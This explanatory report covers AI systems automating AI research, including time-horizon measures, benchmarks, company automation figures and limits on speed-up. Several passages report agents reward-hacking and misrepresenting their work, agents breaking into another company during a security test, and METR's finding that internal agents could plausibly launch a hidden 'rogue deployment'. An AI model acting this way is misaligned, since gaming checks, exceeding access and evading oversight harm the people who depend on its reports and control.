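# Automating AI research and development with frontier models: capabilities, resources needed and why it is treated as a risk

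## What AI research consists of and what it means to automate it

Automating AI research means using AI systems to do some or all of the work that people would otherwise do to research and develop new AI models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. Most of the automation now comes from agents. An agent is an AI model that works towards a goal by using tools in a loop. The model writes a command, a computer executes it, and the output goes back to the model, which then writes the next command. The *Technical primer* published on 30 November 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reports that agents inside AI companies write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects, AI systems also propose and test ideas. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

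Definitions of AI research differ in scope. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, counts work that improves what AI systems can do, including the design of better chips. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) also counts research on safety and security. An agent that searches a new model for dangerous behaviour is doing AI research under this wider definition, but probably not under the narrower one. The wider definition fits practice better, since OpenAI, for one, reports using agents to train, evaluate and secure its future models.

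The idea of automating AI research is much older than the practice. In a 1951 talk titled *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Alan Turing predicted that thinking machines, once started, would soon outstrip human powers. In a mid-1960s essay, the statistician I. J. Good argued that because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine better than any person at such work "could design even better machines", leading to what he called an "intelligence explosion". As Conitzer recounts in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), the idea remained theoretical for over half a century.

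According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), automating AI research became a practical question in 2025 and 2026 because the best AI systems could by then finish AI research tasks that take human experts hours or days, up from a few seconds in 2023. Over the same period, AI companies used these systems to work on their own code. At Anthropic, which makes Claude, the share of approved code written by AI rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026.

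### The work of building a model

Leading AI companies divide the work roughly between research scientists and research engineers. According to Toner and colleagues, the scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and allocate the computing budget. The engineers write the code, keep experiments from crashing, look for bugs and assemble datasets. In practice, the two roles overlap a good deal.

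The companies that make frontier models, the most capable AI models, publish little about how they do it, so a small open project is easier to follow. *ZGCM-1* (2026), by the ZGCM Team at Zhongguancun Academy in China, describes how the team built a model with 7.4 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), with AI agents helping throughout. A frontier model is far larger but goes through roughly the same stages.

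Research starts with a question. The ZGCM team, for instance, asked whether a model learns faster when it trains on easy texts before hard ones. A researcher finds such a question by reading other people's results, looking at where the last model failed, and guessing which of many possible fixes is worth the computing time. An agent that took over this stage would have to propose candidate questions, discard the poor ones and rank the rest.

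Then someone has to write the code, which includes the training program, the change being tested and the scripts that spread a job over many chips. A person writes some code, runs it, reads the error message and tries again. To delegate this, the person describes the change in a paragraph and the agent repeats those steps on its own. Much of this work suits delegation because a program that crashes or fails its tests gives the agent a definite problem to fix.

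Preparing training data takes a lot of work. A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a short word or part of a word. General training of ZGCM-1 used about 4.2 trillion tokens from web pages, scientific papers, program code and mathematics texts. People choose the sources, write filters to remove garbage and duplicates, and decide how much of each kind of text to include. Language models can now do much of the sorting. Toner and colleagues describe companies using them on a massive scale to judge which documents to keep. Models can also write new training text.

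Researchers try ideas on a small scale first to avoid finding a mistake halfway through a training run that lasts months. The ZGCM team looked for a good mix of data with a model about a twenty-fifth of the final size. They also compared six designs for the attention mechanism, the part of a model that relates each word to the words before it. They trained a model with each design on 10 billion tokens and recorded its speed and its loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. One design processed 9,566 tokens per second on each chip, with a loss of 1.93. A similar design was slightly slower and reached 1.92. The team chose the faster one. An agent can launch all six runs, restart the ones that crash and put the numbers in a table. Deciding whether the extra speed is worth a hundredth of a point of loss is a separate task, which a person can keep even after handing over the runs.

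The large training run, or pre-training, applies the chosen recipe at full scale. At frontier companies it can take three months or more. People watch the loss, deal with failed machines and sometimes intervene, relying more on rules of thumb than on theory. An agent can monitor the run, but to replace these people it must also be able to stop or change a run on which the company has spent a great deal of money.

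Pre-training produces a model that continues text well but does little else, and later training makes it useful. ZGCM-1 was trained on another 600 billion tokens with progressively longer documents, then fine-tuned on worked examples, and then trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. The human work in these stages is writing the examples, building the practice tasks and deciding what deserves a good score. One company employee at the Georgetown workshop had used internal AI tools to generate around a thousand practice environments, far more than they could have built alone.

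In evaluation, people find out what the model can do and where it goes wrong. The ZGCM team handed part of this stage to language models, which helped to break abilities down into parts, draft test items and write scoring programs. Researchers set the boundaries of each ability, and audited and approved the drafts. The tests then ran without human involvement. Automating all of evaluation would mean also letting agents choose what to test for and decide whether the results are good enough.

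Researchers have to decide what to pursue at every stage. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, divides these decisions into direction-setting and authorization. Direction-setting means choosing research questions and the experiments that would answer them. Authorization means approving steps that would have severe or hard-to-reverse effects if they turned out to be wrong, such as starting a costly training run, deploying a model or weakening the oversight of agents. A company could let agents choose experiments for months and still require a person to approve any results before they went into the next model.

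### Three degrees of automation

"Automation" can mean anything from better autocomplete to a laboratory that runs without people. For any piece of work, it helps to ask who chose it, who did it and who judged its quality.

| Degree | Who sets the task | Who does the work | Who judges the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI assists | A person | A person, with AI help on single steps | A person |
| AI carries out a set task | A person | An agent, from start to finish or in large pieces | A person, at least at the end |
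| AI sets and judges its own research | An agent | Agents | Agents |

Published scales divide this into more levels. Pistillo and colleagues use one that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. At AL3, "AI collaborates", agents do large chunks of the work under close direction while people make the decisions and combine the results. At AL4, "AI leads", agents complete most of a task from a high-level request while people supervise, correct and approve the work. Both levels belong in the middle row of the table. A person still requests the work at AL4, which is easy to miss when a company announces that AI "leads" some share of its research, because the word suggests that the AI chose the research.

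Real arrangements do not always fit one row. For example, a company can have agents check other agents' work while people still set every task. Pistillo and colleagues therefore treat handing over review separately from handing over execution.

The degree of automation also varies between stages of a single project. Nine core contributors to ZGCM-1 rated eleven kinds of research task on their own five-level scale, whose top level requires the AI to form research objectives itself. The team then agreed on a level for each task. They placed deployment engineering and running and monitoring experiments at level 4. They placed designing the model's architecture and learning algorithms at level 2, where AI executes procedures that people have specified, and all other tasks at level 3. One of the 99 individual ratings was a 5. These are nine people's opinions about their own workflow on a fairly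 small model, so the exact levels don't mean much. The gap between operational and design work is more believable, since participants at the Georgetown workshop also found AI most useful for engineering.

### Internal deployment and two uses of compute

Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that made it, whether or not the company ever releases it. An AI company that automates its research with its own models is deploying them internally. Toner and colleagues found that researchers often begin working with a new model before its public release. A model that no outsider has tried may therefore help build the next one.

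Research agents also use computing power, or compute. Inference compute runs a finished model, and an agent uses it with every step it takes. Experiment compute goes to testing research ideas, as in the six attention trials, and doesn't include the final training run. If agents propose a hundred experiments overnight, generating the proposals takes inference compute and testing them takes experiment compute. A company could therefore run an enormous number of agents and still make slow progress if most of them were waiting for chips to run experiments on.

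### When improvement becomes recursive

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same, with little or no human work. Each improved system must also be better at making the next improvement, so improving a model many times is not enough by itself.

An AI system can build and improve another AI without improving itself, as a small trial by Conitzer shows. Conitzer, as an ordinary user, asked a commercial AI system to train as large a language model as it could from scratch, and a single high-level request was enough. When Conitzer then asked it to improve the model, the system tried all kinds of changes, apparently with some success. The small model contributed nothing to its own improvement, and the large system was no better at such work afterwards.

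*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this requirement to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, who in the 2000s defined recursive self-improvement as expanding a system's capacity to improve, not just its performance on tasks.

The strictest version of self-improvement that *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* describes is Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 Gödel Machine. This theoretical agent may rewrite any part of its own code once it has formally proved that the change is beneficial.

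*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) proposes a test that does not depend on proofs. A system achieves "recursive gain" when the successor it helps to build needs less work for the next improvement of similar size, or gets a bigger improvement from the same resources. Recursive self-improvement requires such gains to continue along a sequence of systems. As a hypothetical example, suppose a model needs 1,000 hours of agent work to make its successor a tenth cheaper to train. If the successor needs another 1,000 hours for the next tenth, the improvements continue but there is no recursive gain. If it needs 800, and the model after that needs 650, the process is recursive for as long as the pattern lasts. The test measures work rather than elapsed time. Running more agents in parallel can speed up progress even while each improvement takes more work than the one before.

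Many experimental systems labeled "self-improving" fall short of this. They propose changes, test them and keep the good ones, but the rules for proposing and testing stay largely fixed. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) classes such systems as precursors. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a more practical relative of Schmidhuber's design, comes closer because it tests modifications to its own agent by experiment, and the modified agent takes part in the next round.

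*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that recursive self-improvement can run through a whole research organisation of agents, people, automated graders and computers, provided that the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for the next. The word "self" misleads people into thinking that one program must rewrite its own code.

There is less agreement on how much human work the definition allows. The AI Security Institute reserves the term for full automation, with no human intervention needed. Conitzer describes a working group in October 2026 that had trouble with the same question. If people may still do some of the steps, recursive self-improvement has arguably already begun, and the group was unsure what to call a process in which people only supply hardware or approve proposals. The question is difficult partly because the absence of people and the compounding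 of gains are separate conditions. A fully automated loop could produce smaller gains with each cycle, and a company with people at every stage could still find each model a better research tool than the last.

An intelligence explosion is an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Recursive self-improvement might cause one, or it might stop after producing somewhat better models. Chan, Winter and colleagues focus on an explosion driven by software alone, because a company can use an improved model for research almost immediately, while better chips require years of manufacturing and construction. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey by Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), concludes that systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing the next ones, but that no study has yet established self-improvement that reliably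 accelerates.

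## What AI systems can do in AI research

AI agents are now good at research tasks that produce a clear score within minutes or hours, such as making a training program run faster. They are much less reliable when the goal is vague or results take weeks, and people are still better at judging which research is worth doing. Most published tests use quick, easily scored tasks, so a high score often overstates what an agent can do in a working laboratory.

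### How a research agent works

A research agent repeats a short cycle in which it reads the task and the code, proposes a change, runs it, and keeps or drops it based on the result. Suppose a researcher asks an agent to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that trains an existing model further on new examples. The agent runs the script unchanged to get a starting time, say 60 minutes. It finds that the chips sit idle while the program fetches each batch of text, so it edits the code to fetch batches in advance. The edited script crashes. The agent reads the error message, corrects a line and runs the script again, and it finishes in 52 minutes.

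The agent has to check that the edited script still trains an equally good model, because skipping half the training examples would also make the script faster. If it does, the agent builds on the edited script, and otherwise it restores the old version. Then it looks for the next thing to speed up.

The agent also needs a record of what failed, or it will try the same bad idea twice. In a 2023 technique called Reflexion, the model writes a short account of each failure and receives it as part of its input on the next similar task. According to Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), an explainer on a Chinese news site, Reflexion solved 91 per cent of a set of Python problems without any change to the model's parameters, compared with 80 per cent for the best earlier result.

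Huxiu describes a system called AIDE² that ran unattended for eight days and produced seven successive improved versions, which also did better on tasks it had not practised on. No one has shown that the later versions were better at producing further improvements, so AIDE² doesn't meet the definition of recursive self-improvement.

The cycle works best when the score is quick to obtain and hard to dispute. Sakana AI, a Japanese company that builds automated research systems, entered an agent in a 2025 programming contest to find the best solution to an optimisation problem. The agent came first against 804 human participants. Another Sakana system wrote a new formula for training mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. The formula helps spread the work evenly among the sub-networks, and researchers can measure its effect with a short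 training run.

If a result takes three months, as a large training run can, an agent gets only four attempts a year, so its ability to try hundreds of things helps little. An instruction like "make the model more helpful" is hard for a different reason, which is that no program can measure helpfulness directly. A second AI model can act as judge, but Huxiu reports that in one such experiment, Meta-Rewarding, the model that evaluated the judges drifted towards giving high scores.

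Training methods probably explain much of this unevenness. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, points out that reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. Reinforcement learning is much harder to apply to tasks like choosing a research direction, where results take a long time to confirm and people may disagree about what counts as success.

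Agents also tend to make shallow changes. On a test called AI4AI-Bench, most agents left the core learning algorithm alone, according to Huxiu.

A pilot experiment on the fine-tuning task gives some idea of how much newer models help. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, randomly assigned participants to work with either Anthropic's Opus 4.6 or its newer Fable 5. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to make the script run faster. Those using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Every participant used an AI model, so the experiment doesn't measure how much faster people work with either model than without AI. It also covers a single task with an unusually clear score, and it counts human hours rather than computing costs.

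### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of what agents can do on their own. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, at which an agent should succeed with a given reliability. A model with a 50 per cent horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours. The agent itself may take more or less time than the expert.

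To calculate the horizon, METR first times people on the tasks. In the original study, according to the blog emptysqua.re, METR paid testers extra for speed or success and gave them up to eight hours per task. It then took the geometric mean of the successful times as the task length, so times of one hour and four hours would give a length of two hours. The models attempted the same tasks with no time limit and a generous token allowance.

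METR then fits an S-shaped curve to each model's successes and failures. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, explains this step in detail in *METR Time Horizons*. The chance of success is p = 1 / (1 + exp(b·log t − a)), where t is how long the task takes a human, and a and b are numbers that METR estimates for each model. A higher a means a more capable model, and a higher b means that success drops off faster as tasks get longer. The 50 per cent horizon is the time at which b·log t equals a. The 80 per cent horizon is always shorter, because b·log t has to be about 1.39 lower than a.

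The horizons in the table for models from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR's January update, *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). Those for GPT-2 and Claude Opus 4.6 come from a short summary, *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). The figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which cites reporting by The Information.

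| Model | Year of release | 50 per cent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | about 3.5 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 2025 | 1 hour |
| o3 | 2025 | 2 hours |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a work week |

From 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months. Growth has since sped up. With the January tasks, METR found a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. According to Faisal, the doubling time was roughly 3.6 months by November 2026, or about a tenfold increase per year.

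The trend is more reliable than the individual estimates. METR's 95 per cent confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from just under three hours to just over twelve. Of the 228 tasks in the January suite, 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of those and estimated the rest. The choice of tasks also affects the estimates. When METR revised the suite, its estimate rose by 55 per cent for GPT-5 and fell by 57 per cent for one version of GPT-4.

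*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, tested how much errors in the human completion times could affect the results. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were consistently too high or too low. METR also leaves out attempts in which people failed. Counting them would raise the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, presumably because the tasks were harder for people than the times from successful attempts suggest. The reanalysis could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger testers, which could also change the doubling time.

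Each doubling of the time horizon also doesn't represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take humans two to thirty minutes, longer tasks were almost no harder for the AI systems. Going from three minutes to thirty was therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the fast growth in horizons around the time of GPT-4 may have come from models passing through this easier range.

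A horizon also depends on the scaffold, the software around the model that gives it tools and breaks up its work. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that in late 2024 the best scaffolds raised average success by almost 40 per cent over a minimal setup on SWE-bench, a test in which agents fix problems in real software projects. METR's figures are for models in its own scaffold, so a company that has spent months building tools for its researchers may get better results from the same model.

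The most serious gap is that the tasks include little work that depends on judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, added longer and more open-ended tasks. One asked models to design new AI evaluations for METR to use. Newsroom America reports that METR staff found none of the designs useful, though they rated Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. There were too few such tasks to tell how fast models are improving at them. A horizon of a work week therefore applies to work that a computer can grade, and nobody has a comparable number for work that depends on judgement.

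### Tests of AI research

RE-Bench was METR's earlier attempt to test research ability directly by comparing agents with human experts on AI research tasks. METR made it part of the time-horizon suite, and by January 2026 the newest models could do nearly everything in that suite. A high RE-Bench score alone would probably no longer distinguish between leading models.

PostTrainBench, which Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, tests whether agents can automate post-training, the training that follows pre-training. Chan, Winter and colleagues cite it as evidence of agents' progress on research tasks. It is closer to the real work of an AI company than programming puzzles are, but it covers only one stage of model development. Even a perfect score would be weak evidence that an agent could choose an architecture or notice that a training run costing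 millions was going wrong.

OpenAI introduced its own measure, the self-improvement index, with GPT-5.6 in July 2026. According to Huxiu, the index covers finding faults in research systems, running machine-learning experiments, helping to improve another model, and optimising training recipes and GPU kernels, the small programs that run calculations on AI chips. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9 per cent, up from 41.7 per cent for GPT-5.5.

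That increase is hard to interpret because OpenAI has not published the full tasks, their weights or the formula that combines them. If there were four kinds of task with equal weight, a rise of 16.2 points could mean that the model improved by about 16 points on each, or by 65 points on kernels and not at all on the others. Although the score is also called the RSI Index, it does not measure how close OpenAI is to recursive self-improvement or what share of AI research the model can do.

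OpenAI's later evidence is easier to interpret because it concerns recognisable tasks. In *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), the company announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't include a success rate, so a system that completed such a task one time in five might still qualify.

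In November OpenAI published success rates for AI agents on its own research work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents finished 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models. An average over all the tasks would hide this variation.

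GPT-6 also failed some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that had taken experienced people hours or days to solve, as Chan, Winter and colleagues note. Debugging research is often harder than debugging ordinary software, because the program may run without any error message and still produce a model that is slightly worse than it should be. The cause could be in the data, the code or the idea itself.

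### Three demonstrations

AI systems have gone beyond set exercises in three cases, by finding a new method, taking a project from idea to paper, and forecasting experimental results.

The first, in *Automated weak-to-strong researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues (April 2026), concerns a problem in AI safety. People may one day have to supervise models more capable than themselves, and nobody knows how well that would work. Researchers study a small-scale version in which a weak model labels examples, with some mistakes, and a stronger model learns from the labels. They try to train the strong model to outperform the weak one. Chan, Winter and colleagues count this among the cases in which AI systems have beaten human experts, because the systems came up with better solutions on their own.

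This is impressive, but the problem also suits an agent because researchers in this field normally know the correct answers to the test questions and can score each training method with a number. An agent can try a method, check its score and try another. People had already done the hard conceptual work when they decided that a weak model could stand in for a human supervisor. A method that scores best in the small-scale experiment may still fail with real people and a much stronger model, and the experiment's scores can't rule that out.

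The AI Scientist, developed by Sakana AI and academic colleagues, covers more of the research process. It generates research ideas, runs the experiments and writes them up as a complete paper, and it can also review papers. Its creators described it in *Nature* on 26 March 2026. Their main evidence was that one of the papers it wrote had passed peer review at a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference.

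Workshops are usually easier to get into than the main conference, and reviewers rarely rerun the experiments. They judge whether a paper is clear, plausible and interesting enough to discuss. The acceptance is therefore good evidence that an AI system can produce a competent small paper from start to finish, but weaker evidence that the finding was important or even correct. One acceptance isn't enough to estimate how often the system succeeds. A publishable paper is also of little use to an AI company, which needs improvements that work in its next model.

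The third demonstration is about choosing between research ideas before using computing time to test them. From *Predicting empirical AI research outcomes with language models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025), Chan, Winter and colleagues conclude that AI systems can in some situations predict better than human experts which ideas will work. They also cite results from Anthropic on predicting which next step in a project is worth taking. If a team has forty ideas and enough chips to test five, even a modest improvement in picking the five could save a lot of money.

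I think this is consistent with METR's finding that models are poor at designing useful evaluations, because the two results concern different abilities.

Researchers can check afterwards whether an idea raised a given score. It is harder to check whether the score was worth raising, and forecasting the results of experiments doesn't test that.

### From test scores to usable work

Agents do noticeably worse on the work companies give them than benchmarks suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared internal data from OpenAI and Google with estimates based on METR's chart of time horizons, the length of tasks that agents can complete at a given reliability. At 80 per cent reliability, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's real-world horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal puts the real-world horizons at an adjusted 16 minutes for OpenAI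 and about nine minutes for Google, which implies chart-based estimates of roughly nine hours and six hours.

Naam's ratios are probably only rough. Naam derived the benchmark figures from the models' scores on a general capability index rather than from METR's own tests. Employees' requests also differ from METR's tasks in many ways besides difficulty; an employee may, for example, leave out something that any colleague would know. And agents can finish nearly half of all tasks lasting two to four hours and still have an 80 per cent horizon of 16 minutes, if many failures come from misunderstood requests or missing files, which can make a short task fail as easily as a long one. Still, these problems are unlikely to explain all of such a large gap.

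In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's daily work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two models ranked highest on its own capability index. The tasks come from one organisation, and much of its work is probably research and writing about AI rather than building models.

One reason for the gap is that automatic grading checks only part of what makes work good. SWE-bench counts a change to a program as correct if it passes the project's tests. In their March 2026 paper, *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*, Whitfill, Wu and colleagues examined whether the people who maintain such projects would accept these changes. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a shared program.) According to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows*, maintainers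 rejected about half, citing poor code quality and broken project conventions.

Maintainers also reject plenty of human work, and a person could often fix a rejected change in a few minutes, so the rejected half of the agents' work isn't worthless. But the rejections do affect how to read other benchmark results. Sakana AI reports that the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agent that modifies its own code, raised its SWE-bench score by 30 percentage points, more than doubling it. The share of its changes that a maintainer would accept may have risen much less. Sakana has also seen self-modifications that pass benchmarks and then fail in deployment.

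Agents also engage in reward hacking, which means raising their scores without doing what their designers wanted. The problem is almost as old as self-improving software. According to Huxiu, Douglas Lenat's EURISKO, a 1981 program that wrote and rated its own rules, produced a rule that added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule found something. This raised the rule's usefulness rating almost to the maximum.

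Modern agents have more ways to do this. An agent that has to speed up a training script could save the finished model from an earlier run and load it instead of training a new one. Chan, Winter and colleagues list cheating and misrepresenting work among the weaknesses of current systems. In one 2026 incident, OpenAI's agents broke into another company during a security test. When METR revised its suite in January, it removed or changed tasks partly because they were easy to reward-hack or had scoring errors.

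The usual defence against reward hacking is to keep some tests hidden from the agent. AIDE² did this, and Huxiu reports that it reduced reward hacking without eliminating it. Hidden tests catch a change that works only on the visible tests, but not a mistake shared by both sets of tests, so someone still has to read the code.

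## How much of their own research AI companies hand to AI

By the summer of 2026, AI was writing most of Anthropic's code, and OpenAI's research agents were running for about three times as many hours as its researchers worked. These figures come from the companies, which choose what to count and how. They are good evidence that AI does a large share of the work, but much weaker evidence that AI is improving faster as a result.

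### Anthropic's figures

The best-known figure is the share of Anthropic's code that Claude writes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's shared codebase that May. Anthropic considers this a conservative count because its tracking misses some of Claude's lines, and the code not attributed to Claude includes lines that other software generated automatically. The company's leaders have given a figure of 90 per cent or more, but they also counted scripts and experimental code.

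Anthropic also tracks how much code each engineer merges per day. The amount stayed flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025, when Claude became able to run code as well as suggest it. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls this figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures quantity rather than quality.

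Staff estimates are lower. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees on its research teams about Mythos Preview, its strongest model at the time. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the model as with no AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. In an earlier Anthropic survey, employees reported using Claude in 60 per cent of their work, with a 50 per cent gain in productivity. Most could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work.

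That survey also found that 27 per cent of the work done with Claude would not have happened otherwise. In a later example, from April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but they didn't save the company four years of labour, because it would never have assigned anyone to the job.

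Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026. The estimate is one of a set of measures introduced that September in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July, and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the degree of automation from AL0 to AL5. Over 90 per cent of the work reached at least AL3, where AI collaborates, and 26 per cent reached AL4, where AI leads. None reached AL5, full autonomy.

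IT之家 puts the initial share led by Claude at under 1 per cent in February, while Chan, Winter and colleagues put it at 1 per cent in March. Both can be right, and in either case nearly all of the growth took place within about half a year. A more important difference is that Chan, Winter and colleagues describe the 26 per cent as work that AI completed autonomously under high-level supervision, whereas AL4 requires the AI to complete only most of a task.

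One weakness of the index is that Claude rates Claude's own work, and a model that overrates AI work would inflate the result. The choice of records could also distort the index, because writing code leaves many records, while a conversation in which two researchers agree to abandon a project may leave none. The sample therefore probably contains too little of the work that people still do themselves.

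Anthropic also uses Claude to judge whether Claude's coding sessions succeed, which it defines as clearly completing the user's tasks without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76 per cent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one such session, Claude investigated a routine upgrade that had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave it access to the computers and little else, and in about two hours it traced the crashes to one obscure debugging setting. Anthropic estimates this would normally have taken two to three days.

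### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI reported in September that its research organisation used 3.1 "agent-workdays", each eight hours of running time, for every day of human work in mid-August 2026. Before June, the agents' total running time had been lower than the staff's total working time. The ratio doesn't measure how useful the work was, since an agent that spends eight hours on a dead end counts as much as one that finds a serious bug. OpenAI also counts everyone in the research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

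By then, the median researcher, ranked by agent use, was using over $600 of inference a day at OpenAI's customer prices, and a tenth of the staff used over $7,000. The programmer Simon Willison estimated the median researcher's earlier use from OpenAI's chart at about $50 a day in April and $150 in June, followed by a steep climb from late July (Willison, 2026). His best guess is that employees had just gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, some of the climb may reflect a higher price per token rather than more work.

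OpenAI also sorted the text its agents produced by type of work. In January, most of it was code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category had grown, notably technical help and experiment monitoring, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the text. This fits the view that people set the direction, although the amount of text is a poor measure of who does, since a decision to cancel a project can fit in one sentence.

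Some of the more convincing evidence that researchers rely on AI comes from small changes in how they work. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in a main technical support channel also declined, and they do not appear to have moved to another channel staffed by people. Researchers would have kept asking colleagues for help if agents had not been solving their problems.

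Over the six months to July, people still had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI points out that its computing power had also grown a great deal since 2025. The record therefore can't show how many of the extra experiments were due to agents.

Google has published less detail. Chan, Padarath and colleagues cite a figure from Google's parent company, Alphabet, that AI generated half of Google's new code in early 2026. Google has also stated that its staff use AI, to varying degrees, in almost all work on code, technical design and research ideas. Chan, Winter and colleagues report this statement and a similar one from OpenAI, both taken from METR's work with the companies. Such statements are compatible with almost any degree of automation,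 because an engineer counts as using AI whether they accept one suggested line a day or delegate a whole project.

### What METR learned from inside the companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from 16 February to 16 March. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information about how they used them. METR wanted to know whether agents working inside the companies could escape human control. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs on its own without people knowing.

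Claude led only about 1 per cent of Anthropic's research work when METR's four-week period ended, according to the company's own index. METR's conclusion therefore applies to agents with a much smaller role than they had by August.

METR later examined the speed of research directly at one company in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic shared confidential evidence but kept the right to redact it, while METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other companies speed up their own AI development. That reason is plausible, but the redactions mean that outsiders can't check the central judgement for themselves. Even with access, uncertainty remained, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations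 and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to put it together.

### Why a share of the code is not a rate of progress

When AI does 90 per cent of the coding, research speeds up by much less than ten times, because coding is only part of the work. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, 40 of them spent on coding, and AI takes over 90 per cent of the coding. Even if the AI needs no time and nobody has to check its code, this saves only 36 hours. The project still takes 64 hours, so the largest possible speed-up is 100 divided by 64, or about 1.56 times.

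In general, if coding takes a share *c* of the time and AI takes over a share *a* of the coding, the speed-up can be at most 1 / (1 − *ca*). If coding takes 40% of the time, even automating all of it would make the whole process at most 1.67 times as fast. The parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the speed of the whole, a principle computer scientists call Amdahl's law.

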